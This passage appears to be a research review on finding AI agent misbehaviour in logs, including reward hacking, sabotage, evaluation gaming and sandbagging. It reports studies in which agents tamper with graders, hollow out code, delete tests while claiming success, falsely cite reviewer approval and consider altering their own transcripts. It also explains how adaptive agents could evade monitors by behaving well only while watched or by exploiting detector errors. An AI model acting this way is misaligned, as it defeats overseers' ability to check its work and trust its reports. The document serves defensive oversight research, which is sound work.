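Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) report a much worse result in *BenchShield*. They gave a language model the task description, trajectory and score for a sample of 40 hacked and honest runs. It was right only 36.4% of the time, missing 65% of the hacks and flagging 62.5% of the honest runs. Random guessing would probably have been more accurate, though the sample is small.

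Zheng and colleagues attribute this to missing evidence. The model had access to what the agent tried, but not to the grader's code, which determines whether a trick can affect the score, or to the records of what the grader received. On a different set of runs, their full system, which collects such evidence while the agent works, reached a verdict in about seven of every eight cases and was right in 96% of those.

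Several differences between the studies help to explain these results. The contrast between hacks and honest runs was unusually sharp in Terminal Wrench, because the hacks came from agents told to cheat and the honest runs from agents without that instruction. The judge was also a frontier model, which can often work out what an unfamiliar command does, whereas Belenky's detector had to learn this from a few thousand runs. Zheng and colleagues' collection includes honest runs on tasks with an open loophole, and hacks that are hard to recognise without the grader's code.

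These results all come from trained detectors or language-model judges, not clustering. Belenky and colleagues tried clustering with HDBSCAN in an early design. The clusters barely matched the hack labels, with an adjusted mutual information of 0.054, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. But they clustered the output of a model already trained on labels, and the clusters partly reflected the prompt used to name them. The result is therefore a poor guide to how well clustering would work on raw actions.

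The table below shows the trace each kind of misbehaviour tends to leave in a log and the comparison most likely to reveal it.

| Behaviour | Typical trace | Useful comparison | Published clustering results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | One trick repeated across runs | Other models on the same tasks, or the same model with the loophole closed | Several finds, mostly on coding benchmarks |
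| Sabotage | One plausible edit with harmful content | The same agent on similar work that it has no reason to damage | None known |
| Evaluation gaming | Different behaviour in tests and ordinary use | Matched test and ordinary runs | None known |
| Deliberate underperformance, a form of evaluation gaming | Failures that look ordinary | The same agent with and without a reason to fail | None known |

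### Reward hacking

Clustering is best suited to detecting reward hacking because every agent that attempts a task can exploit the same loophole in the benchmark, so the same trick tends to recur. Hodoscope found only this kind of misbehaviour. However, agents can repeat a trick without using unusual commands.

In Terminal Wrench, about 62% of the hacks were "hollow implementations", which pass the tests but contain no real logic. An agent producing one writes a file and runs the tests, just as an honest agent does, so counting actions wouldn't separate the two, although the text of the file might. Only 15% of the hacks involved reading the grader's code or an answer key, and 12% replaced system programs or libraries. Both kinds should stand out more than hollow implementations.

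Even a trace in the text of an action can be easy to overlook. In one of Zheng and colleagues' cases, an agent had to write a program to make a simulated two-legged robot walk, jump and run. When the grader ran the program, it also changed the robot's description file, making the robot almost weightless so that nearly any movement would pass the physics check. The agent's actions were ordinary edits to the file it was supposed to write, and the tampering would happen only after its run had ended. Clustering on a summary such as "wrote a movement generator" would group this run with the honest ones. But a comment in the code described a "checker-friendly near-massless model", which a reviewer reading the full edit would probably notice.

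Other hacks are obvious when compared with an honest run. In another of Zheng and colleagues' tasks, agents had to match billing records that belonged to the same customer. One agent built a program to do this, while another downloaded the answers from the benchmark's public repository, and both got full marks. The download would stand out among runs of this task, unless most other agents had done the same.

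A developer can also create the comparison by changing one thing about the task. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes an experiment in which coding agents had to write a software library with or without access to the tests. Agents without access built too little of the library, while those with access put the behaviour that the tests checked into a throwaway demo and left the library unused or missing. The researchers found this by examining the finished code rather than by clustering actions, but logs from such an experiment would suit a clustering study.

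There is also some evidence that hacks can form clusters in data from inside a model. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) applies k-means to gradients, the numbers that describe how training on an answer would change the model. One of the two clusters consistently had a higher share of honest answers when the researchers repeated the clustering with different random seeds. But computing gradients requires access to the model's weights, and the result doesn't show that the same groups would appear in an action log.

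### Sabotage

A single act of sabotage can do harm. Suppose an agent writes a script to test whether a safety filter blocks harmful requests, and the script skips any request that takes too long. If the most harmful requests tend to be slow, the filter will look safer than it is. The log shows only that the agent wrote a test script and ran it. Skipping slow requests is common and often sensible, so a reviewer would have to know which requests were skipped to see the problem.

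One such edit can't form a cluster, and it may not be an outlier either. It is better to compare many runs in which the agent might have a reason to do damage with similar runs in which it has none. For example, reviewers could examine 200 scripts for safety research and 200 for ordinary software. If they found serious flaws in 16 of the safety scripts and 8 of the others, the flaw rate would be twice as high for the safety scripts, but the difference of 4 percentage points would be only about 1.7 times its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

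Clustering would play only a small part in this comparison because people would first have to find the flaws by testing the scripts. Clustering could then group the flaws by type and show, for instance, that most of the extra flaws weaken the same safety check.

Real cases to study are also hard to find. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research when used as coding assistants inside an AI lab. The researchers found no confirmed cases of sabotage, though two of the models often refused to do some of the work. Open refusals don't count as sabotage, although they are easy to cluster because agents state them explicitly and in similar words.

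Nobody appears to have published a test of clustering on sabotage. Researchers could run such a test by planting known acts of sabotage in a log of honest runs and measuring how much a reviewer has to read before finding one. They should include single acts as well as repeated ones, since using only repeated acts would make the test much easier.

### Evaluation gaming

Reviewers can tell that an agent behaves differently in tests only by comparing its actions there with its actions in ordinary use. A single run isn't enough, because asking for permission before deleting a file in a test is good behaviour whether or not the agent would have asked in ordinary use.

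Here is an invented example of how often two models ask for permission before deleting files.

| | Test runs | Ordinary runs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Model B | 88% | 80% | 8 points |

The tests may involve more valuable files, which would make any careful agent ask more often. If that explains model B's 8-point gap, it leaves 22 points of model A's gap unexplained. That remainder is a good reason to read model A's runs, though it doesn't prove gaming. However, if both models game the tests, subtracting one gap from the other hides some of the gaming.

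Matching the tasks is difficult. Souly and colleagues collected runs from real deployments to separate whether a model might suspect a test because the task is implausible or because the environment looks artificial. They point out that some high-stakes tasks probably don't occur in current deployments, so there may be no ordinary runs to match them with.

Clustering would also give misleading results if the datasets were poorly matched. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) provides 413 trajectories from evaluations and 333 from deployment to test whether models can tell them apart. Only 24% of the evaluation trajectories come from agents using tools, compared with 44% of the deployment ones. Clustering all 746 would probably separate chats from coding sessions and reveal little about gaming.

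Simulated deployments may match production more closely than traditional alignment evaluations do. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that signs of test awareness were roughly 100 to 1,000 times more common in traditional evaluations than in production, while rates in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of production rates. A developer could therefore use simulated runs as the sample of ordinary behaviour in a comparison before releasing a model.

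A model that is told it is in ordinary use may still suspect a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose prompt said they were deployed still put the chance of a test at 15% to 55%. If an agent suspects a test in both halves of the comparison, it may behave well in both, and the gap between them will disappear.

Developers already make one such comparison, using the model's words. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam mentions being tested during evaluations and during deployment. The rates were similar except in an evaluation of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. Beam's developers warn that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. An action log without the agent's words would lack even this evidence, so a monitor would have to find differences in what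 the agent does.

### Deliberate underperformance

An agent that fails on purpose can imitate a weaker agent. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could tell the difference. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless a "password" was present. The password could be a special marker in the prompt or an unusual way of formatting the tools. A second team tried to identify the underperforming models, using language-model agents to compare the transcripts and a weaker model known to be honest as a reference.

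After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed Cedar, which had learned to imitate the weaker model, and wrote that it was "the only model that should be deployed". They also estimated a more than 90% chance that each of the three harmless models was underperforming.

The auditors did suspect the other underperforming model, Oak, partly because its tool calls kept failing in a set of hacking challenges. But the reference model had similar failures, so this was only weak evidence. A cluster of failed tool calls might have helped the auditors find these runs faster, but it wouldn't have shown whether Oak was failing on purpose.

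Comparing Oak with itself under different tool formats would have been much more informative, but the auditors didn't know that the format mattered. A real agent might underperform because of something equally obscure in the prompt, and a developer can test only a limited number of possibilities.

Deliberate failure is sometimes easier to recognise in multiple-choice tests. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing should give about 25 correct answers. A score of 10 is about 3.5 standard deviations below that, which strongly suggests that the model recognised the right answers and avoided them. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. Counting how often a model picks each position could reveal this, although most agent tasks don't have answer positions.

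*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test that tries to distinguish deliberate underperformance from incompetence using behaviour alone. The test applies to a simple mathematical model of repeated choices, so using it on coding agents would take much more work.

### Can a log show intent?

A more general objection to looking for sabotage or deliberate underperformance in logs is that intent is a relation between an agent and its trajectory, not a property of the trajectory alone. Suppose two agents take the same steps and give the same wrong answer to a chemistry question, but only one knows the right answer. Their logs are identical, so a clustering program will put them in the same place, and neither a judge nor a human reader can tell them apart.

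Yew, one of the harmless models in Taylor and colleagues' experiment, was a copy of the honest reference model with extra layers that only made it look larger. The auditors found it suspicious that Yew repeated commands that had already failed. Because they expected a more capable model, they mistook ordinary incompetence for deliberate failure.

A defender of clustering can reply that reviewers only need the log to find cases worth investigating, and can then use other evidence to establish intent. Suppose an agent used a database function that lets attackers in, although a safe one was available. A developer can swap which function is safe, update the documentation to match, and run the task again. If the agent switches to the other function, and keeps choosing the unsafe one after each further swap, carelessness is a poor explanation.

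Training can also provide evidence that a model has been holding back. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct example from an evaluation restored the full performance of both underperforming models. But it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model had been holding back.

The reply seems right for reward hacking and for much sabotage, where the act is a problem regardless of why the agent did it. A developer still has to repair a rewritten test or a broken safety check. The reply is much weaker for agents like Cedar, whose transcripts gave the auditors no reason to investigate. It also doesn't help researchers measure how many cases a monitor misses, because they can't reliably label the ambiguous ones. Published detection rates therefore probably describe the clearer cases.

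### Is misbehaviour rare?

Intrusion detectors that look for outliers rely on bad behaviour being both rare and different from other behaviour. Deliberate underperformance can look like ordinary behaviour. How rare misbehaviour is depends heavily on where and how people use the agents.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), Zhang and colleagues at Transluce, which makes tools for analysing agent behaviour, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for two behaviours. "Monitor evasion" means weakening monitoring or review without permission, and "overselling" means making misleading claims about the work. They counted a case as severe if it was flagrant or had significant consequences.

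| Sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat, a public dataset | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own coding agents | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

These rates come from language-model judges, so some of the cases may be false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless sessions as severe, more than half of the SWE-chat cases could be false alarms. The very low rates in Transluce's own sessions suggest that the judge wrongly flags fewer than 1%, although one organisation's sessions may be easier to judge.

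SWE-chat contains about 95 sessions with severe monitor evasion. They include quite different acts, such as merging code without authorisation, falsely claiming a review agent's approval, and disabling tests. Each kind may be too rare to form its own cluster.

Overselling poses another difficulty because the evidence is a mismatch between what the agent did and what it said. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests. Deleting a test and reporting success can each be legitimate, so a program that clusters single actions could easily miss the contradiction.

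Misbehaviour is more common in some other collections. Zheng and colleagues found reward hacking in 314 (69%) of 456 runs, which they had selected from more than 31,000 public runs. The 314 are about 1% of the full collection, but nobody has checked all the other runs, so the true rate could be much higher.

Cheating can also become common quickly when agents see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on ImpossibleBench tasks, which they could pass only by cheating, but they could report the faulty test instead.

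When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared their submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one went on to cheat.

In a team where 94% of agents cheat, the honest runs would be the outliers, and comparing that team with another like it wouldn't help. A team that had seen only honest work would be a far better comparison group. Another model would be too, at least in this experiment, where Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat.

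Cheating did not always spread. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% of agents to 30% over three further rounds. On the second, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test, so it is unclear how often cheating would spread in ordinary work.

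Reviewers could also use the networks to find cheating that is no longer rare. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others, so a reviewer could look for clusters that grow from one round to the next among agents that share work. That requires a record of which agents saw whose work, which many logs lack. The program would also have to recognise different versions of the same trick, because in the experiment where Vaid checked for copying, every cheating agent had written its own code.

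## Can it work when the agent adapts to being watched?

In most experiments so far, the agents had no reason to hide from the monitor. But a monitored agent may behave differently, and what a reviewer can still find depends on how that change comes about.

The easiest case is an agent that acts the same whether or not it is watched, because the earlier results apply to it directly. Training can create a harder case. If a developer penalises runs that a detector flags, the model may learn to misbehave in ways the detector misses, even if it has no information about the detector. The hardest case is probably an agent that reasons about the monitor as it works and behaves well when it expects to be watched.

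### A limit on every detector

In all three cases, a detector can only use differences between the logs of bad runs and those of good runs. Total variation distance measures how large these differences are. If P(x) is the probability that a good run produces the log x, and Q(x) is the probability that a bad run does, the distance is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|

where the sum covers all possible logs. The distance is 0 if good and bad runs produce every log equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same log. It is also the largest possible gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of logs. Every detector picks out a set of logs to flag. Its true positive rate is the probability that a bad run lands in that set, and its false positive rate is the probability that a good run does. Therefore

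true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

If the distance is 0.2, a detector that flags 5% of good runs can catch at most 25% of bad runs, whether it uses clustering, labels or a language model.

This distance is awkward to calculate for many runs at once. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is easier to work with because it simply adds up over independent runs:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x) / P(x))

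Its unit is the nat. Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(Q‖P) / 2)

Suppose the divergence between good and bad runs is 0.001 nats per run, which is roughly the difference if an agent uses some command in 10% of good runs and 11.4% of bad ones. A reviewer has a batch of 100 independent runs from one agent, either all good or all bad. The divergence for the batch is 0.1 nats, so the total variation distance between good and bad batches is at most √0.05, or about 0.22. At a false positive rate of 5%, no detector can catch more than about 27% of bad batches.

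| Runs in the batch | Divergence | Most that Pinsker's inequality allows | Best detector, if only the command differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 nats | 7% | 6% |
| 100 | 0.1 nats | 27% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 2 nats | No limit | 65% |

The last two columns give true positive rates at a false positive rate of 5%. After 2,000 runs, the bound no longer limits detection, but even a reviewer who knows which command to count would miss about a third of bad batches.

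The example also assumes that every run in a bad batch is bad. If only a tenth are, the gap in how often agents use the command shrinks from 1.4 percentage points to 0.14, and the divergence falls to about a hundredth of its original value, so the reviewer would need about 100 times as many runs. Combining evidence across runs doesn't help detect a single act of sabotage, which appears in only one run.

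Summaries and embeddings are computed from the log, so they can't increase the distance, but they can easily reduce it. The limit may therefore be much lower for a program that clusters one-line summaries than for a person who reads the full text.

### Searching without knowing what to look for

The best possible detector compares a log's likelihood under Q with its likelihood under P, which requires information about what bad runs look like. Without that information, an unsupervised method has to check for many kinds of difference at once.

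Suppose the reviewer in the example tracks 100 behaviours because any of them might matter. To keep the overall false positive rate at 5%, they must hold the rate for each behaviour to about 0.05%. With 2,000 runs, the chance of noticing the extra use of the command then falls from 65% to about 11%. A comparison group shows the reviewer what normal runs look like, but not which behaviours to watch.

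This matters less when the misbehaviour is blatant. Zhong and colleagues found that MiniMax-M2.5 looked into the project's history so often that a reviewer could set a very strict threshold and still notice it. Adaptation matters because it can make a blatant difference subtle.

### When looking normal costs the agent something

An agent that tries to look normal has to forgo a harmful act only if the act requires unusual actions. For example, if it can pass a test only by opening an answer file that honest agents never open, it must either leave a record of opening it or not cheat. But an agent that can weaken a safety test with one plausible edit doesn't have to change its behavior, because the edit already looks normal.

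*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that evading a monitor makes cheating less effective. The researchers let agents cheat on research tasks and had a panel of language models review the submitted code and scores. The panel missed 6.5% of the 505 confirmed hacks, but only 0.4% of those with top marks for effectiveness. In a further experiment, the researchers told agents to revise cheats the panel had caught, for up to five rounds. The average effectiveness of the hacks fell from 8.2 to 6.2 out of 10, while their ratings for novelty and disguise rose. Agents left the experiment once they got past the panel, so the later rounds covered a different mix of agents and tasks. Still, the results suggest that a monitor can make cheating less rewarding even when it doesn't catch every cheat.

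Huang and colleagues also grouped 923 descriptions of cheats by similarity. The panel missed 3% of the cheats in the largest group, but 53.5% of the 43 that fitted no group. So the cheats that the panel found hardest to recognise were also the ones that a clustering program would have most trouble showing as a pattern.

The same problem occurs in computer security, where attackers have defeated several intrusion detectors by making malicious activity look normal. However, *ProvAgent* (2026) describes a newer design that held up in one such test.

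### Training against a detector

Suppose a developer penalises cheating during training, using a detector that catches 90 of every 100 cheating runs. The other 10 earn full reward. Training makes rewarded behaviour more common, so the model shifts towards the kinds of cheating in those 10 runs. The same detector may eventually miss most of the cheating, because training has moved Q closer to P in the features it uses.

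In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues connect such failures to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems that it could pass by overwriting the tests. They penalised answers that a monitor flagged. The monitor was either a language-model judge or a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. In most runs, the model still learned to cheat.

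The researchers then simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. At 70% and 90% accuracy, the simulated monitors did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate before training. A real monitor tends to make the same mistake on the same kind of answer, which a model can learn to exploit in a way it can't with random mistakes. A detector's accuracy on old logs is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work during training.

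Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating, but they also encouraged the model to shift its activations away from what the probe recognised. With one strong penalty, 40% of runs ended up producing only wrong answers. Dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalising them prevented this shift in activations, though some runs still exploited mistakes that the probe had made from the start. With judges, dropping flagged answers had no benefit.

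A detector that stops raising alarms during training may have stopped working. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, penalized a model during training for settling on its final answer early in its reasoning, a sign of cheating in their set-up. By the end of training, the median score for early settling was zero in all six runs, but the share of answers that passed the visible test and failed a hidden one ranged from 9% to 94%. The hidden tests clearly revealed these differences between runs, but the monitor's scores did not.

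Neither study trained a model against a clustering monitor. The same selection would presumably occur if a developer penalised every run in a suspicious cluster, because cheating runs that were grouped with honest ones would escape the penalty. Fixing the loophole is safer because it removes the reward for cheating no matter how the run looks.

### An agent that reasons about the monitor

An agent that can tell when someone is checking could behave normally until the check ends. Its logs up to that point would have the same distribution as a good agent's, so no detector could do better than guessing. An agent might also interfere with the evidence. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident explored ways of altering their own transcripts.

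Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculates how much harm a one-time check allows. Suppose a system that passes an assessment can then carry out H tasks with nobody checking, and a harmless system passes with a probability of at least 1 − γ. An adversary that stays inactive until the system passes can add, on average, at least

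H(v − p)(1 − γ)

violations, where v is the violation rate while the adversary is active and p is the ordinary rate. With 40 tasks, rates of 90% and 22.5%, and a pass probability of 95%, this comes to 40 × 0.675 × 0.95, or about 26 extra violations. A stricter test doesn't lower this number as long as harmless systems still pass it equally often.

The calculation assumes that the adversary knows when the assessment is over, but rough clues may be enough. In one of Singh's experiments, a language model controlled the timing of an attack on an agent and received only unreliable hints about the assessment. The model put the chance that the assessment was over at 7% during the assessment and 74% afterwards.

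Monitoring that continues after approval works much better. When a monitor could permanently withdraw approval, violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks, even though the attacker could see the monitor's rule and its current score. Withdrawing approval also reduced the number of tasks the system completed. Singh's monitor had an advantage over clustering because it counted violations that a trusted scorer had confirmed. The attacker was an outside program interfering with the agent, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents would behave this way on their own.

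### When misbehaviour enters the comparison data

As with Hodoscope, a monitor's signal is weaker if the comparison group contains some of the same misbehaviour. If a share c of the comparison runs is bad in the same way as the runs under review, the total variation distance between the two groups falls to

(1 − c) × TV(P, Q)

With 30% contamination, a distance of 0.5 drops to 0.35. This can happen without any agent planning it, for instance when cheating spreads between agents that see each other's work.

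Updating the comparison data can add misbehaviour to it, as with the impostor detectors, and a slow increase is the hardest to notice. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when the share of runs containing some behaviour is more than 2 percentage points above its average over the previous four weeks. If the share jumps from 1% to 11%, the alarm goes off. If it rises by half a point each week, it is never more than 1.25 points above the recent average, and it reaches 11% after 20 weeks without an alarm. A fixed baseline of 1% would catch the rise in the fifth week, but harmless changes would also set off the alarm.

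Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, observed both problems in simulations of agents that answer questions and learn from one another. A monitor with fixed limits repeatedly raised alarms about ordinary learning. A monitor whose limits followed recent behaviour detected an agent that turned bad quickly but mostly missed one that did so slowly. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off. Their monitor could not distinguish good changes from bad ones, so one way to ease the trade-off is to have a person inspect each change before adding it to the baseline.

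### Has anyone tested a clustering monitor against adaptation?

Nobody appears to have tested whether a clustering monitor can still find an agent's own misbehaviour after the agent has adapted to the monitor. Zhong and colleagues report no such test for Hodoscope. The gap extends beyond clustering. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or anomalous agents, and only one included attackers who adapted to the detector.

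*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test. Its monitor is designed to detect people who split a cyberattack into harmless-looking pieces and give them to agents through different accounts. It scores how suspicious each request is, embeds the request and places it in a cluster with similar requests from other accounts. When a cluster contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they form an attack.

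In simulated traffic, this monitor caught split attacks about 30% earlier than one that read each conversation separately, but the advantage shrank as harmless traffic increased. A red team then had full access to the monitor for two months to try to get past it, and the researchers used what they learned to improve it. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the attackers reused variants of the same attack across accounts.

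This is good evidence that clustering can remain useful against people trying to avoid it, provided they repeat themselves. It is weaker evidence for unsupervised monitoring of agents, because the adversaries were people, the clusters relied on suspicion scores from another monitor, and a language model made the final decision.

A less similar test had a much worse result. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes a detector that learns to recognise unsafe prompts without labels. Adaptive attacks succeeded on 98% of 50 harmful requests with one model and 94% with another. The detector flagged none of them, although the attacks were not optimised against it. The paper claims only that the detector can catch new attacks by people who have not adapted to it.

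### What a defender can do

Developers should first store logs where the agent can't edit them, because this is fairly cheap and every other check depends on it. In the Hugging Face incident, agents could edit only non-authoritative copies, and METR found no case in which an agent had rewritten its earlier record. Developers also have to protect the software that reports each action, since a secure archive can still contain false reports. Even accurate records won't reveal a harmful action that looks ordinary.

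Checking outcomes can reveal such actions, and this method has the best experimental support. In Huang and colleagues' repeated rounds, 56 combinations of model and task eventually produced a cheat that got past the panel. Rerunning the submissions on data that the agents had not seen exposed all but five of these cheats. This figure may somewhat overstate how well reruns work, because the researchers also used rerun evidence to confirm which submissions were cheats. A second review of the old evidence was evidently much less useful. A new panel of different language models, which saw the same code and scores as the original panel, missed 44 of the 56.

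Outcomes are harder to check for some tasks than for others. A developer can write hidden tests for a function that counts days between dates, but there may be no separate way to check a long research report. The tests also have to stay hidden and out of training, or the model may learn to pass them as well.

Keeping a detector out of training preserves its signal but gives up a tool that can reduce cheating. In one of Wong and colleagues' set-ups, a strong judge with a low threshold almost eliminated answers padded with invented facts. A developer could use one detector in training and keep another for checking afterwards, but the two need to rely on different evidence. When Qwen3-4B learned to get past one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in its training fell by 30% to 34%. For the later check, hidden tests would probably be better than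 another judge or a second clustering program that reads the same summaries.

Developers should also be careful about telling an agent why a detector flagged its work. Huang and colleagues compared two kinds of feedback across 79 combinations of model and task. When agents received the panel's decision, its reasons and a history of their attempts, they eventually got a cheat past it in 40.5% of the combinations, compared with 20.3% when they were told only that their work had not been accepted. These agents were instructed to evade the panel, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the history. Withholding the reasons could also keep an honest agent from correcting a real mistake.

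Vetting the comparison data is slower because someone has to read the runs, and repeat the work when a new model or tool changes what is normal. Naagarajan and Streif's activation detector still worked with many ordinary failures among its trusted runs, but runs containing the trick a reviewer is looking for could do more damage. Keeping a small, carefully vetted set of runs fixed alongside a larger set of recent ones would at least show how far normal behavior has shifted.

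Random human review is the only one of these defences that selects runs regardless of what they look like, so an agent can't lower its chance of selection by imitating honest runs. If 1% of runs are bad, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, and reading the sample takes 100 hours at 20 minutes per run. If 0.1% are bad, the same chance requires about 3,000 runs and 1,000 hours. The reader also has to recognise the bad run, which is hard when the only evidence is one plausible edit, so it makes sense to spend some of those hours rerunning the agent's work and testing the result.
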